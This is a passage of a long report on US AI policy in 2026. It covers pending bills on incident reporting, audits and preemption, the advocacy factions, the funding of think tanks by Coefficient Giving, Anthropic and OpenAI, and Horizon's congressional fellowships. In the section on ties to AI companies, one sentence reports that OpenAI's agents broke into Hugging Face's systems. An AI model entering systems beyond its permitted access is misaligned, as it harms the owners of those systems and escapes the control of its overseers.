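Two advocacy groups, the Alliance for Secure AI and the AI Policy Network, endorsed the AI Incident Reporting Act in an announcement from Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office, *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*. The bill would require notice to congressional leaders within 48 hours only when a report presents an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, though the announcement implies that the deadline covers any evidence that a model can improve itself. The bill has at least one supporter from outside Moran's party, George Whitesides of California, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9477* (2026).

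*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), written for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a voluntary national reporting hub. House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a voluntary programme under the federal standards agency. Voluntary reporting is cheaper than compulsory reporting and may build trust, but companies with a lot to hide have little reason to take part.

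Moran's compromise would make reports compulsory and protect the companies that file them. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the company in court, and no government could use it to regulate or punish the company, except for breaking the reporting rules. Agencies could still use it to prevent a danger to the public. Lawyers would probably dispute where preventing a danger ends and regulating a company begins.

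The June draft also included protections for employees who report problems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. No such protection appears in the sponsors' summary of the July bill. The omission matters because employees are often the only people who know that a company has not disclosed a problem.

### Outside audits and who may do them

The annual auditor in the FRONTIER Act would check whether a company had followed its own safety plan. The licensed evaluator, which the bill calls an independent verification organization, would judge whether the plan was good enough. The evaluator would report at least every six months and have 72 hours to alert the Secretary to an imminent catastrophic risk.

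Fathom, a group that promotes this model, argues that a fixed testing method would soon be out of date. It wants the government to license competing evaluators, let them improve their methods and revoke the licences of those whose work fails. It also wants officials to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before an emergency.

The bill's weak point is that each developer chooses its own evaluator, so evaluators may compete for customers by being lenient. The main safeguard is that an evaluator can lose its licence if the models it approved prove unsafe. Congress's audit office would also report every year on whether evaluators were independent in practice. But losing a licence after a one-time disaster is a mild penalty, and evaluators would be almost immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, because a victim would have to prove that an evaluator's wilful misconduct caused death or serious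 injury.

Advocates also disagree about who should qualify as an evaluator. In November 2026 ethanelasky reported hearing from people involved in writing bills that evaluators might have to be for-profit companies, wait for a period before hiring former employees of AI companies, and refuse money from funders with ties to those companies. The last condition could exclude any group that Coefficient Giving supports, because Dustin Moskovitz, who funds it, was an early investor in the AI company Anthropic. Together the conditions might rule out METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and other established evaluators such as Apollo Research and Transluce.

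This is hearsay from private conversations, and the July text contains none of these conditions, though it would allow officials to add them. An applicant for an evaluator's licence would have to demonstrate "its independence from the artificial intelligence industry", and a Commerce Department official would write the rules on conflicts of interest and funding. The test for the annual auditor is narrower, requiring that neither the auditor nor the developer have a financial interest in the other. A nonprofit with a grant from an investor in Anthropic could probably pass the auditor's test and still fail to get an evaluator's licence.

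There is a reasonable case for strict rules, because an evaluator whose main donor profits when a laboratory does well has a conflict of interest, even if nobody acts on it. But few people know how to test frontier models, and strict rules could exclude many of them because they have worked at the companies that build the models. ethanelasky fears that a company could hire a less capable licensed evaluator and then point to the licence if something went wrong. The for-profit condition is the hardest to defend on grounds of independence, because a commercial evaluator would depend for its income on the companies it evaluates.

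### Limits on chip sales

Export controls require companies to get federal permission before selling advanced AI chips to certain countries, especially China. Matsakis found that some groups in Washington were pushing for tighter controls in 2023. National security officials like them because they help keep the United States ahead. People who worry about catastrophe like them because fewer developers would have the computing power to build dangerous models.

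Opponents reply that American chipmakers lose sales while Chinese companies gain a reason to make their own chips. Supporters can accept some of this and still think a delay of a few years is worthwhile. But the alliance is awkward for groups worried about catastrophe, because promoting a policy as a way to beat China is unlikely to end officials' preoccupation with technological superiority, which worried Open Philanthropy in 2019.

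### Federal preemption

Pro-development groups mainly ask Congress to override state AI laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends almost entirely on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, so it is a weak argument for any particular bill.

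The strongest objection is that Congress might abolish state rules without replacing them with anything as good. The June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could not have required companies to test models before release, though they could still have regulated how people use AI. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that technology companies praised the draft and consumer groups criticised it. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but judged that its preemption clause made it worse than nothing. Some conservatives also objected, including Representative Chip Roy of Texas, who called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The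 pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

The sponsors made two concessions. Their July bill would block new state requirements only on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft, then endorsed the bill, according to Capitol Releases. In November Trahan proposed letting states keep any law more protective than the federal one, an arrangement known as a floor.

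A federal floor, which states could exceed, addresses most of the objections but gives industry little of what it asked for, because a company that operates nationally would still have to meet the strictest state's rules.

### A ban on superintelligence

Sanders and Casar's bill would create a federal agency, ban artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and pause the development of advanced AI. ethanelasky considers it the only pending bill much more ambitious than the rest. The advocacy group ControlAI has drafted its own bill, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, proposes a treaty.

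One objection is that foreign companies would carry on after American ones stopped. A treaty could address this, but it would need China's agreement and a way to check that everyone had stopped. A ban on superintelligence alone is also difficult because developers cannot be sure what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. Pausing advanced development as well would avoid this problem, but it would also stop a great deal of work that might be harmless.

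### The main camps

These groups fall into more than two camps, and Gage divides the field into six factions. Her AI Safety faction wants binding rules for the leading laboratories because it thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic. The Tech Right expects abundance from AI and wants one federal law in place of state laws. The AI Populists, who include technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors, think the problem is who controls AI rather than the technology itself.

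The other three are AI Ethics, MAGA Populists and Pragmatists. Organisations that campaign against bias and surveillance fit best under AI Ethics. According to Gage, Pragmatists shape the text of bills and stay out of campaigns. MAGA Populists overlap with the sceptics in The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, who come from the religious and populist right and worry about lost jobs and the power of Big Tech. MAGA Populists and AI Populists both oppose data centres but have little else obviously in common.

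The map fits groups that spend money on elections better than think tanks and policy advocates, because election spenders have to pick sides. Americans for Responsible Innovation, for example, could belong to at least three factions, since it works on both present and future harms and its principles include keeping America's lead and resisting concentrated power. Its president, Brad Carson, also speaks for Public First, which Gage puts in the AI Safety faction.

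A group's faction also doesn't reliably predict its position on a bill. Gage treats the Alliance for a Better Future as an ally of the Tech Right, yet the group praised a bill with mandatory audits and emergency stop orders. Both the American Federation of Teachers and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, support the People-First Chatbot Act, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Celebrates House Introduction of the People-First Chatbot Act* (2026). Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* mentions an AI bill that put Steve Bannon and Elizabeth Warren on the same side. Funding doesn't clearly distinguish the factions either, since people or companies at the frontier of AI fund both the Tech Right and AI Safety.

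### Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms

Groups that want regulation have argued for years about which harms should come first. The disagreement became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit worried about catastrophic risk, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas write that some of the most deeply felt criticism came from other researchers working on AI's risks to society. These critics thought the letter drew attention to speculative dangers and ignored harms the industry was already causing.

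They argue that there is better evidence for biased decisions, invasions of privacy and lost jobs, which have identifiable victims, than for extinction, which is a forecast. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* describes some of the distant risks as sounding "like science fiction". They also argue that Congress has little time for AI. If a congressional aide has half an hour a year to think about it, as the Center for AI Policy's director estimated, a briefing on runaway superintelligence may use up all of that time.

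Critics can also point to the bills' narrow scope. Under the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, so a hiring system that unfairly rejected a million applicants would not count.

Defenders answer that a law against one harm does not prevent a law against another, and that some of the same tools serve both. Outside auditors, for example, can check AI systems for bias and for whether they help with biological weapons. Casar sponsors both the chatbot bill and the ban on superintelligence, so at least one lawmaker sees no conflict. The House received the chatbot bill and the FRONTIER Act within two weeks of each other in July 2026. Congress evidently still gave some attention to present harms while it was occupied with catastrophic ones, but this doesn't show how much more it would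 have done about present harms otherwise.

The evidence about the public is better. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed participants news headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more to begin with. This counts against the idea that worrying about one kind of harm makes people worry less about the other. It does not settle the argument about Congress, where staff time and space on the calendar are scarce.

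The two agendas can conflict more directly in a bargain over preemption. A group that cares mainly about catastrophe might agree to give up state laws that protect people from other harms in return for a strong federal safety law. The July version of the FRONTIER Act avoids most of that trade by leaving state laws on child safety, privacy and consumer protection in place.

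## Who pays for the groups

Think tanks and advocacy groups have little to sell, so they depend on donations. In 2024, for example, Americans for Responsible Innovation had $5.2 million in revenue, and less than $9,000 of it came from other sources. Donors therefore help decide which competing demands on Congress have paid staff to promote them.

Much of the traceable money on each side of the debate comes from technology fortunes. Coefficient Giving is the best-documented donor to the groups that have opened since 2022, but it publishes more about its grants than most donors do, so its share of the total may look larger than it is.

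### Coefficient Giving and its sister funds

Coefficient Giving investigates and recommends grants, but separate entities, backed mostly by the couple Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, usually pay them. The main one is the couple's foundation, Good Ventures. Another is the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, a 501(c)(4) that can pay for lobbying and ballot campaigns. ProPublica's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund* lists Tuna as the fund's president and includes Moskovitz and Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, among its directors. Contributions to the fund rose from $16 million in 2020 to $79 million in 2024.

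AI is a small part of the Action Fund's work. Kindora's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*, a profile based on tax filings, lists campaigns for more housing and against malnutrition among the recipients. Grants in the latest year it covers total $16.8 million. About $3.8 million went to AI groups and projects, and Americans for Responsible Innovation received more than three-quarters of that AI funding.

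Kindora dates these grants to 2025, but the revenue, spending and assets in the same profile match ProPublica's figures for 2024. Kindora's dates are probably a year late, so the table below dates the grants to 2024. It lists grants to groups that work on policy in Washington, as well as OpenAI's grants to think tanks and one grant from a recipient's sister charity.

| Payer | Recipient | Amount | Date and purpose |
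|---|---|---|---|
| Action Fund | IFP Action, the advocacy arm of the Institute for Progress | $1,541,660 | Probably 2023; $341,660 of it for AI policy |
| Action Fund | Federation of American Scientists | $400,000 | Probably 2023; AI policy |
| Open Philanthropy | Foundation for American Innovation | $423,500 | Final grant, after support in June 2023; AI safety policy |
| Action Fund | Americans for Responsible Innovation | $2,948,728 | 2024; general support |
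| Action Fund | GovAI | $400,000 | 2024; general support |
| Open Philanthropy | Center for Responsible Innovation | $3,000,000 | Over two years; general support |
| Center for Responsible Innovation | Aspen Institute | $935,000 | 2024; general support |
| OpenAI | 14 projects, some outside the US | $1,000,000, plus up to $1,000,000 in credits | August 2026; economic and social effects of AI |

The recipients don't all have the same aims. The Institute for Progress opened to speed up science and industry, and Coefficient Giving's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* describes an innovation programme with a similar goal, to "safely accelerate growth and innovation". The Foundation for American Innovation leans right. Its last grant from Open Philanthropy was an exit grant, a final payment for operating costs when a funder ends its support. Open Philanthropy's *Foundation for American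 Innovation exit grant* gives no reason for ending the support.

### Other foundations and individual donors

Jaan Tallinn, who sponsored one of the Center for AI Policy's early funders, gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Several evaluators score each application separately, and Tallinn and a few other donors then decide what to give. A proposal can get money because one evaluator strongly favors it, so the process suits unusual projects better than a committee that had to agree would.

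The Future of Life Institute both receives and makes grants. Open Philanthropy has supported it, as Matsakis noted, but most of its wealth came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. In 2021 he gave it tokens that brought in more than $600 million. The institute can therefore call for a pause in AI development without needing a donor who agrees.

Foundations that care more about jobs, democracy and present harms have begun to pool their money. In October 2025 ten of them, including the MacArthur Foundation, the Ford Foundation and Omidyar Network, announced Humanity AI, a plan to spend $500 million over five years. The plan also covers education and culture, so groups in Washington will get only part of the money. Omidyar Network, which the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife set up, also supports Americans for Responsible Innovation.

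Some individual donors find groups through advisers. Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs give away part of their wealth, recommends the Center for Responsible Innovation, the sister charity of Americans for Responsible Innovation. In *Center for Responsible Innovation*, Founders Pledge praises the charity's ability to work with both parties and argues that few groups turn policy research into proposals that Congress can use. Its examples are mostly activities, such as organising a letter from 90 companies and civil society groups in support of federal money for AI safety work.

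Employees of AI companies may soon matter more than any of these donors. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and the company has matched early employees' gifts at three to one, so a $10,000 gift of shares would have directed $40,000 to charity. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that about half of the staff take part in donation matching.

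In October 2026 Anthropic also announced a public benefit fund that will hold 5% of its shares. That stake would be worth $100 billion if the company went public at a value of $2 trillion. Anthropic says the shares won't be used for lobbying or political giving. That promise still allows grants to think tanks, because most of their research does not count as lobbying. It also doesn't restrict what employees do with their own money.

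### Company grants to think tanks

Companies can fund think tanks directly. In August 2026, OpenAI chose 14 projects on the economic and social effects of AI to share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for using its models (Chalfant, 2026, *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*). The conservative American Enterprise Institute and the liberal Urban Institute will jointly study how AI disrupts work. The centre-left Progressive Policy Institute will design a system of benefits tied to the person rather than the job. Other recipients include the Tax Foundation and the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

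The programme paid an average of about $71,000 in cash per project, and its total cash payments were about a third of what the Action Fund promised Americans for Responsible Innovation. A payment of $71,000 seems unlikely to change the views of an institution as large as the American Enterprise Institute.

The subjects OpenAI chooses to fund may matter more than the amount it gives. OpenAI asked for these proposals in its own policy document, and the winners will study how to spread AI's gains and reduce the harm from its disruptions. A scholar with a grant to design a benefits system has less time to study whether OpenAI should need a licence. The credits also give researchers a reason to use OpenAI's products rather than a competitor's.

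AI companies have also offered nonprofits free tools and even staff, which raises the same problem. In *AI Industry Philanthropy and the Future of Nonprofit Independence*, Varela asks whether such offers are too good to be true. A nonprofit that relies on a free tool may find it awkward to criticise the company that supplies it.

Anthropic has paid for politics more directly, through gifts to the advocacy group Public First Action.

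### A worked example: Americans for Responsible Innovation

In October 2023 Eric Gastfriend, the co-founder of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Matsakis that he was funding the group entirely himself. Its first tax return, which covers September to December of that year, lists $500,100 in contributions and $23,064 in spending, according to the copy on Siviq, a database of nonprofit tax returns.

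These figures fit Gastfriend's statement but do not prove it, because the public copy leaves out donors' names. None of the larger Action Fund grants that Kindora lists for the same period went to the group, which gives the statement some further support.

The next year's return looks very different. Contributions in 2024 were $5,235,582, more than ten times as much, and Siviq again shows no donors' names. The Action Fund's own return fills part of the gap, because a nonprofit that makes grants has to name the American organisations that receive its larger ones. It reported $2,948,728 for Americans for Responsible Innovation. The share is therefore:

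$$\frac{2{,}948{,}728}{5{,}235{,}582} \approx 56.3\%$$

Open Philanthropy's website lists the grant as $3,000,000 over two years for general support. The $51,272 difference is probably due to accounting, since an organisation that promises to pay money later usually records the promise at slightly less than its face value. Counting the full $3 million, Open Philanthropy's share of the year's contributions is 57.3%, and it is a clear majority by either measure.

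The Open Philanthropy grant may not have been a majority of the money that arrived in 2024. Nonprofits that use this kind of accounting count a promised gift as revenue when the donor makes the promise. At the end of the year, donors still owed the group $3.1 million, so it had received only about $2.1 million of the year's contributions. That unpaid sum could include the whole grant. Open Philanthropy could have supplied all of the money received or none of it, and the public return doesn't show which.

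The 56% may also overstate Open Philanthropy's share, because its $3 million was for two years and the other contributions may have been for one. If half of the $3 million was for 2024 and every other gift was for that year alone, Open Philanthropy's share was about 40%.

The calculation should also include the sister charity, the Center for Responsible Innovation, a 501(c)(3) that opened in 2024 and has the same president and executive director. It took in $4,625,300 in contributions in its first year, according to Siviq, and Open Philanthropy recommended a separate grant to it of $3 million over two years. The charity was still owed $1.5 million at the end of 2024, half of that grant, so it probably recorded the full grant that year. If it did, Open Philanthropy supplied 65% of the charity's contributions and about 60% of the $9.9 million that the two organisations raised together.

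Contributions to Americans for Responsible Innovation from other donors came to about $2.3 million in 2024, or 88% of its spending, so on paper it could have kept going at a slightly smaller size without this donor. But it needed the promised money to arrive because it had little in reserve. At the end of the year, its net assets without donor restrictions were $30,427, enough to cover about four days of spending.

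Americans for Responsible Innovation now names its main supporters. It says they include Coefficient Giving, Omidyar Network and Inclusive Abundance Action, along with Gastfriend, the group's president Brad Carson, their spouses, and the donor Steve Newman. This is more than the law requires, but the list has no amounts, so a reader could easily assume that the donors gave roughly equal amounts. Gastfriend's statement was probably accurate in October 2023, but it would have been badly wrong a year later.

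### What public records leave out

The method used for Americans for Responsible Innovation works only when the donor is an organisation that publishes its grants. Individuals do not file public lists of their gifts, so researchers cannot use records to identify the AI Policy Institute's anonymous first donors. Anthropic's planned fund could be just as hard to follow because it will be a limited liability company that Anthropic owns, and such companies do not have to publish the kind of return private foundations do.

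Tax returns sometimes reveal that a few donors gave most of a group's money without naming them. Charities like the Center for Responsible Innovation have to show that they have enough public support, and the IRS doesn't count the part of a large gift that exceeds 2% of the charity's total support. For this charity in 2024, 2% was about $93,000. The excluded amounts came to $3.4 million, so at least 74% of its contributions came from donors who each gave more than $93,000.

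Money also passes through intermediaries. Some Open Philanthropy money reached the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy through Rethink Priorities, so a search of Open Philanthropy's records for the institute alone would have missed it. The Action Fund's list includes $110,000 to the Players Philanthropy Fund for policy research on AI in Europe and Latin America. That fund is a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives money on behalf of projects without their own tax-exempt status. The entry does not list the people who will do the research.

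The Center for Responsible Innovation acted as an intermediary in its first year, passing $935,000 of the $954,332 it spent to the Aspen Institute, a large policy organisation. According to Siviq's copy of the charity's tax return, the charity reviewed the proposal and attended the events that the money paid for. A guest at one of these events might have known that the charity was a sponsor, but would have had to look up a second set of records to find the charity's own donors.

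Lists of grants can also be incomplete. The Action Fund spent $58.6 million in 2024, according to ProPublica, but the grants Kindora lists for that year add up to less than a third of that amount.

Returns become public long after the period they cover. Gastfriend signed the return for late 2023 on April 10, 2025, more than 15 months after that period ended. ProPublica and Grantable's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*, last updated in June 2026, list the Action Fund's latest returns as being from 2024. A group could have received a large grant in January 2025 and lobbied on the FRONTIER Act in the summer of 2026 before any public return covered the grant.

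Gaps in donor disclosure affect every camp. A 501(c)(4) may withhold its donors' names whether it supports or opposes regulation. Coefficient Giving publishes many of its grants, so critics can study it in detail, while a donor who publishes nothing attracts less criticism.

### Whether one large donor produces one opinion

Matsakis argued in 2023 that the new groups differed on details but belonged to one broad ideological tradition, and that lawmakers also needed advice from outside it. Shared funding makes the problem worse. Open Philanthropy has funded Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and the Center for a New American Security, directly or through an intermediary. An aide who heard the same idea from all three in one week might think that three independent experts agreed.

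A donor can produce this kind of agreement without giving orders, by choosing groups whose leaders already share its views. Groups that hope for a grant may also avoid saying things that might displease the donor. Neither would leave written evidence. Americans for Responsible Innovation says it operates independently of its donors. That may well be true, but it doesn't address criticism of how donors choose whom to fund.

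Defenders of Open Philanthropy can point to the variety of groups it has funded. It paid for work at Americans for Responsible Innovation, and also at the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, neither of which began as an AI safety group. A funder that wanted all its grantees to say the same thing would have little reason to support think tanks that want faster technological progress.

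But a difference in mission is weaker evidence than a disagreement over a bill. Some of the groups furthest from the middle on how strictly to regulate frontier AI relied on money from sources other than Open Philanthropy. The Future of Life Institute, which wanted a pause, has a fortune of its own. Open Philanthropy turned down the Center for AI Policy, which wanted licences for powerful models. It may have had good reasons to do so, since the center had real management problems. Still, without other donors, lawmakers would probably have heard a narrower range of proposals.

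Having several donors protects a group's independence only if the group could survive losing the largest one. A group with six donors who each give a sixth of its budget is fairly free, but it is much less so if one of them gives more than half. Americans for Responsible Innovation was in between in 2024, when contributions from everyone but its largest donor could cover most of its spending but it had almost no reserves. Groups could let outsiders judge this by publishing the amount each donor gives beside the donor's name, which would cost very little.

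### Ties to Anthropic and OpenAI

A more serious accusation is that donors have a financial stake in the companies their grantees want to regulate. Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic, made this argument in a post on X. Moskovitz put Anthropic shares into Good Ventures, which funds the evaluator METR and organisations that publicise the dangers of AI. As Anthropic grows, the shares gain value and Good Ventures has more money for both. Bass concludes that the network sells the problem and then the solution, and that METR cannot judge Anthropic independently because its donors would lose money if the company failed.

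Bass puts the stake at more than $7.7 billion, up from $500 million about 16 months earlier, and says it makes up most of the foundation's portfolio. These are his own figures and need confirmation. Even a much smaller stake would create a conflict of interest, because the foundation would still have a reason to want Anthropic to do well.

Open Philanthropy had given about $330 million to reduce AI risk by 2023, well before the rise in value that Bass describes. That rise therefore cannot explain why it took up the cause, which counts against the stronger version of the argument. Bass also exaggerates when he says that METR is on Anthropic's payroll. A foundation that owns shares in Anthropic is a separate organization, and it can keep funding a grantee whose findings embarrass the company.

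The policies that grantees support are poor evidence of whether they are independent. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects to letting AI companies decide whether a risky model's benefits justify its release, a position that would constrain Anthropic as much as its competitors. A defender would call this proof of independence, but Bass could reply that strict rules suit Anthropic because smaller rivals would struggle to comply. If both strict and lenient rules can count as favours to Anthropic, no position a grantee takes could show that it is independent.

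A better test would compare how an evaluator treats different companies, for example whether METR reports problems in Anthropic's models as readily as problems in OpenAI's. Without such a comparison, the accusation is about motive and doesn't show that anyone has acted on it. A motive may be enough to keep an organisation out of an official evaluator's role, where even the appearance of bias matters, but it is a much weaker reason to ignore a think tank's published arguments, which readers can check.

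Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, worries that the money for independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' stock market value. That dependence would exist even if every evaluator were honest. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to investigate. One was Redwood Research, which runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. A crash in AI shares could leave evaluators short of money just when companies were also looking for savings, perhaps in their safety work.

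In October 2026, Coefficient Giving said it would normally donate any shares it receives from investing in AI and biosecurity companies directly to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys mosquito nets. The aim is to keep Coefficient Giving's AI policy work credibly independent, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). The rule is sensible, but it applies to shares received from now on, so it does not appear to cover the Anthropic stake that critics complain about.

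Bans on corporate money have a similar gap. Americans for Responsible Innovation refuses gifts from for-profit companies and from anyone outside the United States, so it can't take money directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, but it could still accept a grant from a foundation that owns Anthropic shares or a personal gift from someone who became rich by working at Anthropic. A stricter rule would restrict gifts based on the source of the donor's wealth, but it would be hard to apply because so many of the people interested in AI policy made their money in technology.

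OpenAI's think tank grants deserve the same scrutiny. The conflict is more direct, because a company that wants favourable policy chooses the recipients. But the sums are small, the donor is disclosed, and most recipients are established institutions with other income. A think tank that openly takes $71,000 from OpenAI is probably freer to criticise it than a young group would be to criticise a foundation that provides most of its budget.

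### Which groups say they are short of money

Complaints about money come mainly from advocates who lobby for binding rules. The Center for AI Policy closed for lack of money, and a former employee complained that funders favoured research over advocacy. Founders Pledge supports that complaint from the donor's side, describing effective policy development as "likely neglected" compared with research. It has an interest in saying so because it is recommending a charity that does this work, but it could have chosen other causes.

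Funders see a different shortage, of people to take on the work. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to start ambitious AI safety projects, describes the obstacle as "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". Both sides could be right, since a funder may have more money than projects it trusts while advocates it doesn't trust cannot cover their expenses.

There could soon be far more money. Stan reports that Berger expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go ahead with their stock market listings. That projection covers all causes, but 1% of it would be $400 million a year, 20 times the former employee's estimate of what donors spend on direct advocacy for AI safety. Dina (2026), in *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*, writes that listings by AI companies could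 bring tens of billions of dollars to effective altruist causes. Some nonprofits are already preparing to expand, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

Lobbying groups may be the last to benefit from the new money. Anthropic's fund will not pay for lobbying, and donors generally get no tax deduction for gifts to a 501(c)(4). Research institutes and charities can accept the money much more easily, so the imbalance that advocates complain about could grow even as total funding rises.

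## Fellowships that place staff in Congress and federal agencies

Donors can also fund placement fellowships, which pay specialists to work for a fixed period in a congressional office, a federal agency or a think tank. The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs the best-known one in AI policy. Horizon had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and expected to place 35 more in 2026, according to a job advertisement on MisuJob, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026).

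Its co-founder Remco Zwetsloot got the idea in 2019 while recruiting for CSET, the Georgetown think tank. Many applicants understood the technology but had never worked in policy, so hiring them was risky. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI, and that there were few programmes he could send the rejected technical applicants to.

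### From application to placement

The process takes most of a year. Applications to start in summer 2027 were due by August 30, 2026, according to Horizon's announcement in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Applicants answer written questions, do interviews and take a short paid work test, and Horizon checks their references. They need to know their subject but don't need policy experience, and past fellows include historians, lawyers and doctors as well as engineers. Each applicant chooses the Congress, executive branch or think tank track.

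From January to March the new fellows train remotely and part-time, so they can keep their jobs. They learn how the federal government works and how to write memos and analyse policy. The training ends with a weekend in Washington, where they meet dozens of people who work on emerging technology.

Matching follows in April and May. Fellows decide which offices to approach. Horizon introduces them, comments on their applications and prepares them for interviews, but doesn't assign anyone to a particular senator. Its introductions probably still affect which offices a fellow gets to meet. Most fellows get several offers, and nearly all find a host.

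During the placement, Horizon pays the fellow's salary and the host directs their full-time work. An ordinary fellow earns $130,000 for a 12-month term, plus $17,000 towards benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving, for a total of up to $153,000 before training costs. Fellows may be able to renew for a second term. Junior fellows earn a base salary of $78,000, stay for six months and can work only at think tanks. Horizon has also added a senior level that pays $190,000 or more, for people with about 12 years of experience.

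Pay has risen. The base salary for most fellows was $105,000 in 2023, when Zwetsloot said Horizon did not want to attract people who would later refuse a government salary.

Most fellows seem to have stayed in the field so far. Horizon reports that over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time roles in policy and government. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, put the figure at 100% when Horizon had made about 50 placements, but cautioned that it was too early to judge the effect on careers. The effect is still hard to judge because Horizon picks people who want to work in public service, and many of them might have found such jobs without the fellowship. "Policy" also seems to include think tanks, so it is unclear how many alumni work for the government.

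Of the 15 fellows in the first group, in 2022, ten worked at think tanks and other nonprofits, three in federal agencies and two in the Senate (Open Philanthropy, 2022). Later fellows worked in more congressional offices. By 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Others have worked at the White House, the Department of Defense and the Department of Commerce, and at think tanks including RAND and the conservative Heritage Foundation.

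### Which rules apply

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay fellows in federal agencies, but it does not appear to cover fellows in congressional offices. Press accounts usually cite it as the legal basis for both kinds of placement, including the Washington Examiner and *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023).

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets the federal government exchange staff with state, local and tribal governments, universities and "other eligible organizations", according to the Partnership for Public Service's *IPA Agency and Candidate Guidebook* (2024). A nonprofit like Horizon would have to qualify under the last category. Regulations in the eCFR require it to show that one of its principal functions is to offer services such as research, advice or education to governments or to universities concerned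 with public management. The head of an agency can then take someone on for up to two years. The agency may pay all, part or none of the cost, according to the Partnership's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Hiring and Placement*.

Since 1997, each agency has decided for itself which nonprofits qualify for these arrangements, and it no longer has to send its agreements to the Office of Personnel Management. An outsider who wanted to count the privately paid specialists working on AI across the government would probably have to ask every agency.

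The Act applies to federal agencies. Its definition of an agency includes a few parts of the legislative branch, such as the Library of Congress, but does not name the offices of members or committees. Those offices follow the ethics rules of their own chamber.

House Rule 24 generally forbids members to accept the services of volunteers or of people whom an outside organisation pays to do congressional work. A select committee reasoned in 1977 that giving an office free labour is logically no different from giving it money, according to the House Ethics Committee. But the committee allowed an exception for fellowships that mainly benefit the fellow's education, rather than the member or the office, and that do not give "undue advantage to special interest groups".

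Horizon can make a fair case on the first condition, since most of its fellows are new to policy and go through months of training. Its 2022 tax return describes the fellowship as an educational experience that also gives policymakers access to expertise. But Horizon tells donors and officials that the government badly needs these people, which describes a benefit to the office. The new senior level adds to this tension, because someone with 12 years of experience who leads a team's work and advises senior decision-makers is hard to describe as mainly a student. A House office that hosted a senior fellow would need a good explanation.

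The second condition is vaguer, and the public argument over Horizon is largely about whether its donors count as a special interest. The Senate has its own rules, so a House office's compliance with Rule 24 would not show whether the senators whose fellows drew attention in 2023 followed the Senate's rules.

### TechCongress and the science fellowships

Outside organisations were paying the salaries of congressional fellows before Horizon existed. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has sent scientists and engineers to work in Congress since 1973, and its programme later expanded to federal agencies. Scientific societies pay for many of the congressional fellows, and they have interests of their own, such as federal research budgets. A rule against interested organisations paying for staff would therefore also affect the AAAS programme, which few people in Washington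 regard with suspicion.

TechCongress is closer to Horizon in subject. It places technologists only in Congress, and its 2026 group has 15 fellows in House and Senate offices and committees. They advise on AI, cybersecurity, privacy, export controls and energy, according to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*. The Washington Examiner counted the same number of Horizon fellows in congressional offices in 2025. Horizon may therefore not be the largest source of technical staff on Capitol Hill, though more of its fellows specialise in AI and biotechnology.

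Horizon has given $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS, according to Impala, a database of tax filings. Impala doesn't list the purpose of the grants. If the grants paid for fellows, Horizon has funded more people in government than it has placed through its own programme.

What sets Horizon apart is how much of its early money came from one source.

### Where Horizon's money came from

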